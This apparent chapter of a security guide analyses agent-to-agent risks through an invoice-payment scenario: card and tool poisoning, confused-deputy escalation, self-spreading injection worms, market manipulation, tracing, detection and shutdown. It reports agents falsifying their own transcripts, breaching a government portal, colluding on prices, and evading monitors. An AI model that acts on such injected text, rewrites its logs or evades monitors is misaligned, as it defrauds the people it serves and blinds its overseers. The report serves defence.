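The invoice agent first has to find the supplier's agent. The company can enter the address in advance, or the agent can look for an Agent Card at a fixed location on the supplier's domain. It can also search a catalogue of agents, but Ghumare points out that no standard one exists, so the agent depends on whoever compiled the catalogue it uses.

Next, the agent reads the card. A card describes skills through names, tags and examples, so a model often has to decide whether "customer account support" includes confirming bank details. The card also gives the address for requests and the login method. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that somebody who alters a card can send calls to another host or remove a login requirement. An attacker can also hide instructions in the descriptions, which the harness may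 pass to the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls this context poisoning. Tool poisoning works the same way, but the instructions are hidden in a tool description.

A2A lets the publisher sign the card so that a client can detect changes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing optional and only recommends that clients check signatures. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately. A signature can also include the web address of the key that verifies it, so a forger could sign a fake card with their own key and include that key's address. The client has to check that the key belongs to the supplier as well as that the signature is valid.

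The invoice agent then authenticates with credentials that it gets outside A2A, for example through OAuth, and sends with every request. The supplier's agent must check the credentials each time and return only data that the invoice agent is allowed to see, but each agent's operator sets those permissions.

After that, the invoice agent sends its question, and the supplier's agent opens a task and looks up the account. The supplier's agent returns the result in a reply, over a connection that stays open, or as a notification to a web address the customer registered. Notifications can arrive twice, so the invoice agent must not schedule a payment every time one arrives.

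| Step | What A2A can secure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent | A fixed location for the card | Whether a catalogue is reliable |
| Reading the card | That nobody changed a signed card | Whether the agent can do what the card lists |
| Authenticating | An encrypted connection and a known caller | How far each side should trust the other |
| Sending the task | Delivery to the supplier's server | What the supplier's agent does with the data |
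| Receiving the result | That it came from that server unaltered | Whether it is true and safe to act on |

### Authentic messages with false content

Suppose an intruder has changed the customer-facing bank details in the supplier's database. The supplier's agent looks them up as usual and returns the intruder's account number. The card's signature is valid, the connection is encrypted, the task identifier matches, and nobody has altered the message on the way.

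A filter that looks for injected instructions finds nothing, because the reply contains only the account number that the invoice agent asked for. A guard model would probably allow the payment too, since the clerk asked for it and the supplier confirmed the account. The confirmation was supposed to expose a forged invoice, but if the thief has also emailed an invoice with the same number, it makes the forgery more convincing.

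An intruder who controls the agent itself can add instructions to the reply. They might tell the invoice agent to save the new number for future payments or to send a list of open orders. The A2A specification requires implementations to sanitise content from users against injection. Sanitising works for database commands, but nobody knows how to do it reliably for ordinary language.

To check the number, the company needs a source the intruder doesn't control, such as its own supplier register or a call to a known phone number. Asking a second agent at the supplier would not help if both agents read the same database.

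### Do agents trust each other too readily?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 18 models with access to a computer's command line would run a malicious command. The command came in a user's prompt, a retrieved document, or a request from another agent, and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. Seventeen models ran it at least once when it came in the prompt, 15 when it came in a document, and all 18 when another agent asked them to, without any disguise or trick.

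The test is good evidence that these models would do dangerous things for another agent. It is weaker evidence that they trust agents more than users, because the two counts differ by only one model. The counts also don't show how often each model would comply.

The older paper *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), by contrast, had models play the trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner and hopes to get some back. Most models sent more to partners described as human than to partners described as agents. But sending money in a game differs from running a command, and these models are more than two years old. Together, the two results suggest that how a model treats its peers depends heavily on the task.

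More capable models aren't necessarily safer when agents message each other. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that in games of deception such as Werewolf, larger models were better at deceiving others but also easier to deceive.

Trusting a peer is most dangerous when the peer has fewer permissions than the agent trusting it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated smart home. A user installed a third-party web browser that came with a search agent. The agent's standing instructions contained a hidden order to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent couldn't operate the lock, so it broadcast a request for help, and the trusted lock agent opened the door. Hidden text on a web page could make an honest search agent do the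 same.

The lock agent is a confused deputy, and it would have refused the request if it had checked the requester's rights. The same check wouldn't stop the false bank details, because the supplier's agent never requests a payment. It only states an account number, which it is allowed to do.

### How an instruction spreads

An injected instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on. Morris II, an experiment with AI email assistants published in 2024, showed that text can make a model repeat that text in its output, which carries it to the next assistant. Lee and Tiwari then studied messages between agents and found, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), that injected instructions spread through a network much like an epidemic.

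Recent self-spreading attacks last longer because agents now keep files between sessions. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a message persuades an agent to change the file that holds its standing instructions. The harness loads that file at the start of every session, so the agent treats the planted text as authoritative and repeats it in shared channels. When the agent has to reword the text, exact-match filters miss it, but each rewording also garbles the instruction a little, which limits how far it spreads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents built on different frameworks, again through stored files and without any action by a person. An operator can make such attacks harder by denying the agent write access to the instruction file.

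Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many others each infected agent infects. Suppose an infected invoice agent messages twenty suppliers' agents before somebody stops it, and 10% of them become infected. If each infection causes two more in this way, 63 agents are infected after five rounds. If a guard blocks 60% of the infectious messages, each infection causes only 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak ends after about five infections in total.

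A guard that misses 40% of attacks would protect a single payment poorly, but it could still stop an attack from spreading widely among agents. This assumes that its misses are random. If all twenty suppliers use the same guard, wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, and the attack will spread as if there were no guard.

### Manipulation in a simulated market

In 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which customers' agents look for restaurants and building contractors, and businesses' agents answer with offers. A typical run had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented credentials, false claims of popularity, or injected instructions.

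Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation, but injected instructions made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the manipulative businesses. The small models also paid more to businesses that merely made false claims about their credentials or popularity. All of these models are now old, and no real money was involved, so the diversion rates are weak evidence about current agents. The results do show that agents in the same market can differ greatly in their resistance to manipulation, which lets a dishonest seller succeed by finding the weak ones.

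The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A seller can exploit this without lying or injecting instructions, so a security filter has nothing to block.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People registered their agents, which then posted and replied to one another. Within days, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that outsiders could read and change the site's database. The site's public code contained a database key, and the developers hadn't set the rules needed to limit what someone with that key could do.

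The database contained about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put instructions into a post from an account that thousands of agents already read. The other agents would have had no way to notice the change, since the platform would have presented the post as genuine.

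Moltbook's developers fixed the flaw within hours after Wiz reported it. It was an ordinary configuration mistake, but agents on such a network may act on what they read. Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to verify whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person running a script. Agreement among many accounts on such a platform is therefore poor evidence.

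### Typed messages and labels of origin

A company can limit what a peer's message can do by accepting structured data instead of free text. A2A supports this. For example, a customer could require a reply with a single field in the format of a bank account number. That format rules out an instruction to search the mailbox but still allows a false account number.

A narrower question gives more protection. The invoice agent could send the account number from the supplier register and accept only "yes" or "no". A compromised supplier's agent could then delay a payment by answering "no", but it could not introduce a new account. This protection works only if ordinary code takes the number from the register. If the model copies the number from the forged invoice, the compromised agent will answer "yes". The two companies also have to agree on every question in advance, which removes much of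 what makes agents useful to each other.

Labels of origin, which the previous sections described for data inside one system, are harder to use between companies because a compromised agent can label its own message as trusted. Companies could send these labels in an A2A extension, an addition to the standard message, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes A2A's guidance that extension data from outside parties is untrusted input. The receiving company therefore has to assign its own label on arrival, and it can confidently record only which company sent the message.

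Lee and Tiwari tested adding a line of text that tells the model a message came from another agent. This label substantially reduced the spread of infections when they combined it with other defences. It can't guarantee protection, because the model still has to interpret it like any other text. The trust game gives some reason to think a warning can help, since most models followed an instruction to trust their partner less, although few followed instructions both to trust more and to trust less.

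### Gateways and distrust of every peer

A gateway can enforce some of this for all of a company's agents. It can verify card signatures, refuse unknown peers, reject replies in the wrong format and limit how many messages an agent sends, which would slow an outbreak. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from a gateway vendor, notes that the caller on the network may be a coordinating service acting for a user in another part of the business, so a gateway that checks only the caller may not identify that user. A gateway also can't check whether a confirmed account number is correct unless it has access to the supplier register.

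The invoice agent asks for a confirmation because it intends to use the answer, so treating every peer as untrusted is not enough of a policy. In practice, the policy has to specify which actions a peer's answer may influence. For instance, an answer could be allowed to put a payment on hold but not to change where the money goes. None of the experiments above tested a gateway or a rule of this kind against a peer that lies.

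### Access control across several agents

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which enforces such rules outside the model. It uses mandatory access control, where a central policy decides what each program may do, regardless of what the program itself would allow. SEAgent labels every agent and database as trusted or "unfiltered", and rates the sensitivity of every tool as low, moderate or high. While the agents work, it builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths.

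One SEAgent rule forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. In the smart home, the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the door, so SEAgent blocked the call and warned the user.

That single case is the main evidence that SEAgent can stop attacks between agents, because Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for such attacks. Their broader results concern injected documents and tool results. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. They also ran teams of five and nine agents on 60 mortgage and travel tasks, but because a language model simulated the tools, they left out the labels and didn't enforce the rules. In the mortgage tasks, the agents met 63% of their goals with SEAgent and 52% without it. Since the rules weren't enforced,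 they can't explain the gain, and the test doesn't show how much legitimate cooperation they would block.

For the invoice agent, they could block nearly all of it. If the company labels the supplier's agent as unfiltered, its reply creates a path to the payment tool, and SEAgent refuses the payment even when the reply is legitimate. If the company labels it as trusted, the thief's account number gets through. The labels don't change while the system runs, so a trusted agent stays trusted even after an intruder takes it over.

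SEAgent can also ask the user instead of refusing. The clerk would then get a prompt for each of sixty invoices a day, and choosing "always allow this pattern" would remove the protection for that path. A better rule would check the payment's account number, which is possible because SEAgent's rules can test the values in a call. But SEAgent permits any call that matches no rule, so somebody has to think of that check beforehand.

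### Trust along a chain

The supplier's agent might pass the question to an agent at its accounting firm, which might ask one at a bank. A2A authenticates each pair of neighbouring agents, and the invoice agent may never learn that the accounting firm's and bank's agents exist. If each of five agents has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5%. The customer can't make even this rough estimate without knowing how many agents are in the chain.

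Requests for approval can travel along the same chain. When an agent needs a permission it doesn't have, it can mark its task as waiting for authorisation, and the agent that called it can do the same, until the request reaches a person such as the clerk. Ghumare notes that this state doesn't authorise anything by itself. But each agent may explain the request in its own words, so the clerk could approve a summary of a summary. If the credential then passes back through the chain, every agent on the way can read it unless the companies encrypt it so that only the agent that asked for it can. The A2A specification recommends sending the credential directly to that agent over a separate secure channel.

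### Coordination that no operator can see

If a thief redirects payments from two hundred customers of the same supplier, each customer's log contains one payment to a confirmed account. Somebody has to compare the logs to see the pattern, but competitors have little reason to share them.

Agents can also cause joint harm without an attacker. In a 2025 experiment with simulated auctions, Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers run by language models were more likely to collude on prices when they could message each other. A company that monitors its own seller would find polite messages and plausible prices. All the agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI, and it still took the company weeks to understand what they were doing. If the agents had belonged to fifty companies, no single operator would have had all the records.

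A regulator or industry body could collect records from many operators and look for such patterns. But it would also collect much confidential business information, and companies would have to agree on what counts as suspicious. A2A has no mechanism for this.

### Split records and shared responsibility

After the payment to the thief, the customer's log shows the supplier's reply, but only the supplier's log shows which record its agent read. Both logs contain the A2A task identifier, so investigators can match them if both companies cooperate. But the supplier may have deleted its log or deny having sent the thief's number.

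An encrypted connection protects a message only in transit, so it proves little afterwards. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, criticises existing protocols for leaving no evidence to stop a party from denying what it asserted. It proposes that agents sign each message and attach an expiry date and limits on how the recipient may use the data. With a signature, the customer could prove that the supplier's key signed the thief's account number, but the supplier could still argue that an intruder had used the key.

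Deciding who should bear the loss is harder than finding out who sent the number. The supplier failed to protect its agent. The customer let its own agent pay a new account without checking the register, and that agent's maker may have sold it as safe for that purpose. A contract between the two companies can settle this in advance, for example by making the supplier liable for confirmations it signs and the customer liable for payments to accounts outside the register. Companies whose agents find each other through a catalogue have no such contract, and A2A doesn't supply one.

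## How is a harmful run noticed, traced and stopped?

A harmful run can go unnoticed for weeks. If the invoice agent pays €4,200 to a thief, the clerk's chat shows only that the money will go out on Friday. The real supplier may be the first to notice, when it asks why it hasn't been paid.

After a harmful run, the company depends on what it recorded during the run. Running the agent again may not help, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

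### What a trace has to hold

An investigator starts with the effect, here the payment, and works back to the cause. That takes more than a list of tool calls.

| Record | Entry for the fraudulent invoice | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk's exact words and the time | Whether anyone asked for this |
| Agent and model version | Versions of the model, harness and standing instructions | Which other runs may have the same fault |
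| User and authority | The clerk, and a token that allows scheduling payments | Who permitted what |
| Tool arguments and results | €4,200, the thief's account number, the bank's receipt | What the agent did |
| Sources read | The email, and the attachment's text as the model received it | Where the account number came from |
| Delegations | The question to the supplier's agent, the task identifier, the reply | Who else took part |
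| Decisions of checks | The gateway's and the guard model's verdicts, with the version of each rule | Which check failed |

The company should keep the attachment's extracted text as well as the file, because the hidden line shows up only in the text.

Refused calls also belong in the trace. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes them in the evidence to preserve, according to the summary in the National Law Review. An agent that is refused one route and then reaches the same goal by another is showing a fairly clear sign of trouble, but reviewers can see this in the trace only if the refusal was recorded.

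### Linking the steps

The records come from different programs, so they need shared identifiers. Each run gets a trace identifier, each step gets its own number, and each step also records its parent, meaning the step that started it. A shortened trace of the fraud might look like this:

```
trace 7f3a   step 1    parent none   clerk's request
trace 7f3a   step 4    parent 1      read attachment
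trace 7f3a   step 6    parent 1      look up order
trace 7f3a   step 9    parent 1      schedule payment
trace 7f3a   step 10   parent 9      payment server calls bank
```

Parent links record which step called which, so an investigator can follow the bank transfer back to the payment call and the clerk's request. The attachment isn't on that path because reading it didn't start the payment. The links don't record where data came from, so the investigator has to search the earlier results for the account number to find its source, unless the company uses labels that follow data through the run.

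Much monitoring software handles these identifiers through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their activity. Its conventions for generative AI define spans, its term for steps, for invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool. They also set standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens used. In the 2025 versions, these conventions still had "development" status, so names can change between releases. If they do, a detection rule written for an earlier release may stop matching without anyone noticing.

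Under the same conventions, software doesn't record the text of prompts and tool arguments unless the developer turns on that recording. A company that keeps the default settings would know that a payment tool ran and how long it took, but not which account it paid. The company would also have to add its own fields for the clerk's approval and the gateway's decision.

### Keeping the record honest and affordable

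Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, so the log should be somewhere the agent can't write. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same one. Each log entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

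h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system the intruder can't reach. The chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, or an action that nobody logged. To catch those, the company needs a second record from the receiving side, such as the bank's.

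How much storage the company needs depends heavily on how it saves model inputs. Suppose it has 20,000 runs a day, each with 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of about four bytes each. Saving every model input in full, including the text accumulated from earlier steps, takes about 200 gigabytes a day, compared with about 8 gigabytes if the company saves each piece of text once and refers to it afterwards.

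Privacy is harder to deal with. A trace that explains the payment also contains the clerk's mail and other suppliers' bank details, and an unalterable log conflicts with a duty to delete personal data. To allow deletion, a company can encrypt each run's text with a separate key, store it outside the log, and record only a fingerprint of the encrypted text in the log. Deleting the key then makes the text unreadable without changing the log. But it destroys evidence, so the National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' guidance with their privacy and retention rules before an incident.

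Keeping records for only a short time can also leave a company unable to explain its own actions. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* describes an unnamed company where a model's verdict automatically isolated part of the production network at 03:14. Six hours later, nobody could establish why, because the traffic records had expired and the system hadn't kept the model's score.

Six hours is short compared with the delays in this year's incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga notes that an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached Services Australia's Medicare portal. A company that deletes its traces after 30 days would have had none left from either incident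 by then.

### Known signs

The simplest detectors check for events that are bad in themselves, such as a connection to an address that thieves are known to use. They need little computing power and their alerts are easy to explain, but they miss anything that isn't on their list of known signs.

A company can also plant canaries, or honeytokens, which are files, logins or records that no legitimate job needs. The accounts department could leave a realistic but fake password in a mailbox and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it. That would catch an outside intruder, and also an invoice agent that uses a colleague's login because its own has expired. Few innocent actions trigger a good canary, but it catches only runs that come across it. The payment to the thief would not trigger one.

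In the autumn of 2026, government agencies published guidance on detecting hostile agents run by outsiders. CISA's alert of 30 November concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use language models to automate attacks. These frameworks use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets, so CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic, according to MeriTalk. It also advises keeping logs together on a separate platform protected against tampering. Six days earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended tripwires, partly because they use up an attacking agent's time and limited number of attempts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports.

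These signs work because current attack tools are built for speed rather than stealth, and that could change. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has warned that decoys will have to change as the tools do, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Bursts will also become a weaker sign as companies run more agents of their own, because routine work can cause them too. For example, an invoice agent that settles sixty invoices at nine in the morning makes 240 tool calls in a few minutes.

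### Unusual behaviour and unusual sequences

A second approach is to learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. For the invoice agent, the baseline could include its tools, the addresses it contacts, its working hours and the amount of text it processes. Suddenly reading 300 contracts would be unusual, even though the agent has permission to read each one.

Token use is a convenient signal because AI providers already measure it for billing. (These tokens are units of text, not access tokens.) In October 2026, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on managing token use. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) lists alerts for unusual activity and approaching limits among its recommendations. A spike may mean somebody is stealing data, and the agencies suggest sending token counts to the system where a company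 collects its security alerts, ExecutiveGov reports. A spike may also mean a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an outsider runs up the bill, for instance by making a model process its own output repeatedly.

Spikes in token use also commonly have innocent causes. An agent rereads earlier text at every step, so a job with twice as many steps uses roughly four times as many tokens. In ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks*, a security officer at the software company Flexera says employees also forget agents that keep running in the background. Many harmful runs cause no spike; for example, an agent uses about as many tokens to pay a thief as to pay the supplier. I would treat a spike only as a reason to open the trace.

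A third approach is to check the order of the agent's steps. Suppose the company's logs contain 1,000 normal invoice runs. After looking up the order, the agent asked the supplier's agent to confirm the bank details in 970 runs and went straight to the payment in two. A detector can score how surprising each step is as −log₂ p, where p is how often that step followed the previous one. The usual step scores 0.04 and skipping the confirmation scores about 9. If the hidden line in the invoice persuades the agent that somebody has already confirmed the details, the agent skips that step and the high score triggers an alert. At sixty invoices a day, normal runs would trigger the same alert about once every eight days, which a clerk can manage.

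Because the score measures rarity rather than harm, the detector can miss a fraudulent run in which an intruder controls the supplier's agent and every step is in the normal order. It may also flag harmless runs when a new version of the model works in a different order, until it has learned the new pattern.

Monitoring sequences of actions matters more for agents that work for hours. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access while monitoring its action sequences. A company's account of its own monitor is weak evidence of how much the monitor misses, but the choice to monitor sequences fits what happened at Hugging Face, where the warning signs were spread over many steps and many agents.

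### Ten thousand false alerts for nine true ones

Harmful calls are rare, so even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 9 harmful calls and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
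|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 989,990 |

Nine of roughly 10,009 alerts are real, or 0.09%. If dismissing an alert takes two minutes, the company would need about 42 people working eight hours a day, and they would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them.

Catching all ten harmful calls would add only one true alert, which would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only nine harmless calls in a million. The guard models with published results have far higher false-alarm rates.

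Grouping alerts by run reduces the reviewers' work much more if they check only runs with several alerts. Suppose the million calls belong to 20,000 runs of 50 calls each, and the ten harmful calls are split evenly between two of these runs. If false alarms are independent, about 39% of harmless runs contain at least one, so reviewers who check every run with an alert have some 7,900 runs to look at. Requiring three alerts in the same run cuts this to about 280, which would almost certainly include both harmful runs.

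That threshold works only because each harmful run contained five harmful calls. A run with a single bad payment would produce one true alert and usually stay below the threshold. In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster in the same runs. Grouping alerts by run then shortens the list a lot, but the number of alerts in a run no longer separates harmful from harmless runs.

Ranking alerts by possible damage makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose only 20,000 of the calls can move money, delete data or send it outside the company, and eight of the ten harmful calls are among them. The detector raises about 200 false alerts and seven true ones on these calls. One person can read them all in a day, and about 3.5% are real. The other two harmful calls are now at the bottom of the list, though they may be the early steps, such as opening a confidential file, that a reviewer would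 most want to catch. Neither grouping nor ranking recovers a harmful call that the detector missed.

### When should a stop be automatic?

The same figures help decide what an alert should trigger. With about 1,100 false alerts for every true one, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than about 1,100 times the cost of a wrong stop. Holding a payment until the clerk has looked at it might cost 50 cents of the clerk's time, so it is worth doing for payments above roughly €550. Shutting down the payment system for an hour might cost €10,000, so doing it in response to one such alert would make sense only to prevent a loss of more than €11 million.

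People are often too slow in deciding to stop an attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, some intruders using the ARTEX attack framework went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. CISA recommends naming in advance the staff who may contain an attack, so that responders at least don't have to search for someone with the authority.

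Stopping a run wrongly also does damage. If the harness kills the invoice agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the next run may pay again. While the agent is stopped, suppliers wait for their money. An attacker who learns what triggers a stop can send invoices full of suspicious phrases until the accounts department can't pay anyone. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't determine how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily.

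It makes sense to automate stops that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as holding one payment or pausing one run, and to leave broad stops to people. If a broad stop is automated, it needs stronger evidence than a model's score, such as the use of a canary together with an unfamiliar outgoing connection. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers with security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

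The company also has to decide what an agent does when its monitor fails. The agencies' guidance includes shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An agent that can pay people should probably stop by default, because otherwise an attacker gains from disabling the monitor.

### Stopping a run and everything it started

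Pausing the loop in the harness prevents the agent from choosing further steps but doesn't stop anything it has already started. Participants in NIST's workshop similarly said that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to many tools and connected services.

Responders therefore have to revoke the run's credentials as well, including refresh tokens and any tokens that other agents obtained in exchange for them. They also have to change any password the agent read during the run. Before revoking a credential, they should save the logs that show how the agent used it. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI gives this advice for ARTEX intrusions but adds that saving evidence must not delay urgent containment.

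Cutting the network connection stops any programs still running from sending data. Responders then look for programs the agent started, jobs it gave to a scheduler and files that run when the machine restarts. If they miss one, it can start the agent again or carry on without it. Tasks the agent handed to other agents need cancelling separately, and an agent at another company may have already finished the task or may not comply.

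How much responders can undo depends on when they act. The company can cancel the scheduled payment until Friday. After that, it has to ask the bank to recover the money, which the thief may already have moved. Responders can restore deleted files from a backup and remove the thief's account number from the agent's notes, but they can't make a contract confidential again once someone outside the company has read it.

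The company should also tell the bank and the supplier whose name the fraudster used. The agencies' guidance recommends also notifying third parties whose systems an agent exploited to reach another system, and giving their responders timelines and transcripts. Those parties may have records the company needs to complete the trace.

### What the October guidance adds

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 has ten practices in five stages. The measures in the last column are examples.

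| Stage | Practice | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Use infrastructure once and then discard it |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Hold drills and agree on severity scores |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Monitor the model, harness, host and network |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | Assume that an agent's output may attack the monitor |
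| Respond | 5. Evidence | Check findings with people and with a model from another family |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Pause similar agents as well |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Share lessons with developers and infrastructure providers |
| Report | 9. Government | Report near-misses voluntarily |
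| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

An agent may not repeat its behaviour after an incident, so responders replay the recorded steps through the repaired controls and check that the controls would now catch them. Practice 7 also covers incidents during training. If a developer merely rewards a model for runs in which the monitor raised no alarm, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. The agencies want recovery procedures that don't reinforce the original behaviour or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

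NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The limits can be implicit, and they may define the task or keep it under human oversight. The harm doesn't have to be a security breach, and one of the agencies' examples is an unauthorised payment. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

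Under this definition, an invoice agent that uses a colleague's password on its own initiative has caused a control incident. An agent that pays a thief because of a hidden line in an invoice has not, since the attacker's text counts as an instruction. The distinction helps responders decide what to fix afterwards, because the first case calls for changes to the agent or its limits and the second for better handling of untrusted text. It helps little during the run, because the alert looks the same in both cases and responders have to hold the payment before they know which one it is.

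The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection and that the monitoring practice leaves out identity systems, which can record the credentials an agent used. His company has an interest in how others monitor their systems, and he overstates the gap somewhat, because the guidance covers limiting access and revoking credentials. But he has a point about detection, because an identity provider logs each use of a login independently of the agent. That log could show that the invoice agent used its colleague's password even if the agent's own transcript didn't.

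The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and said only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. An accounts department that uses an agent has no model weights to preserve and can't inspect its provider's training runs. It can still keep its own logs, plant a canary, rehearse stopping a run and find out in advance whom to call at the bank.
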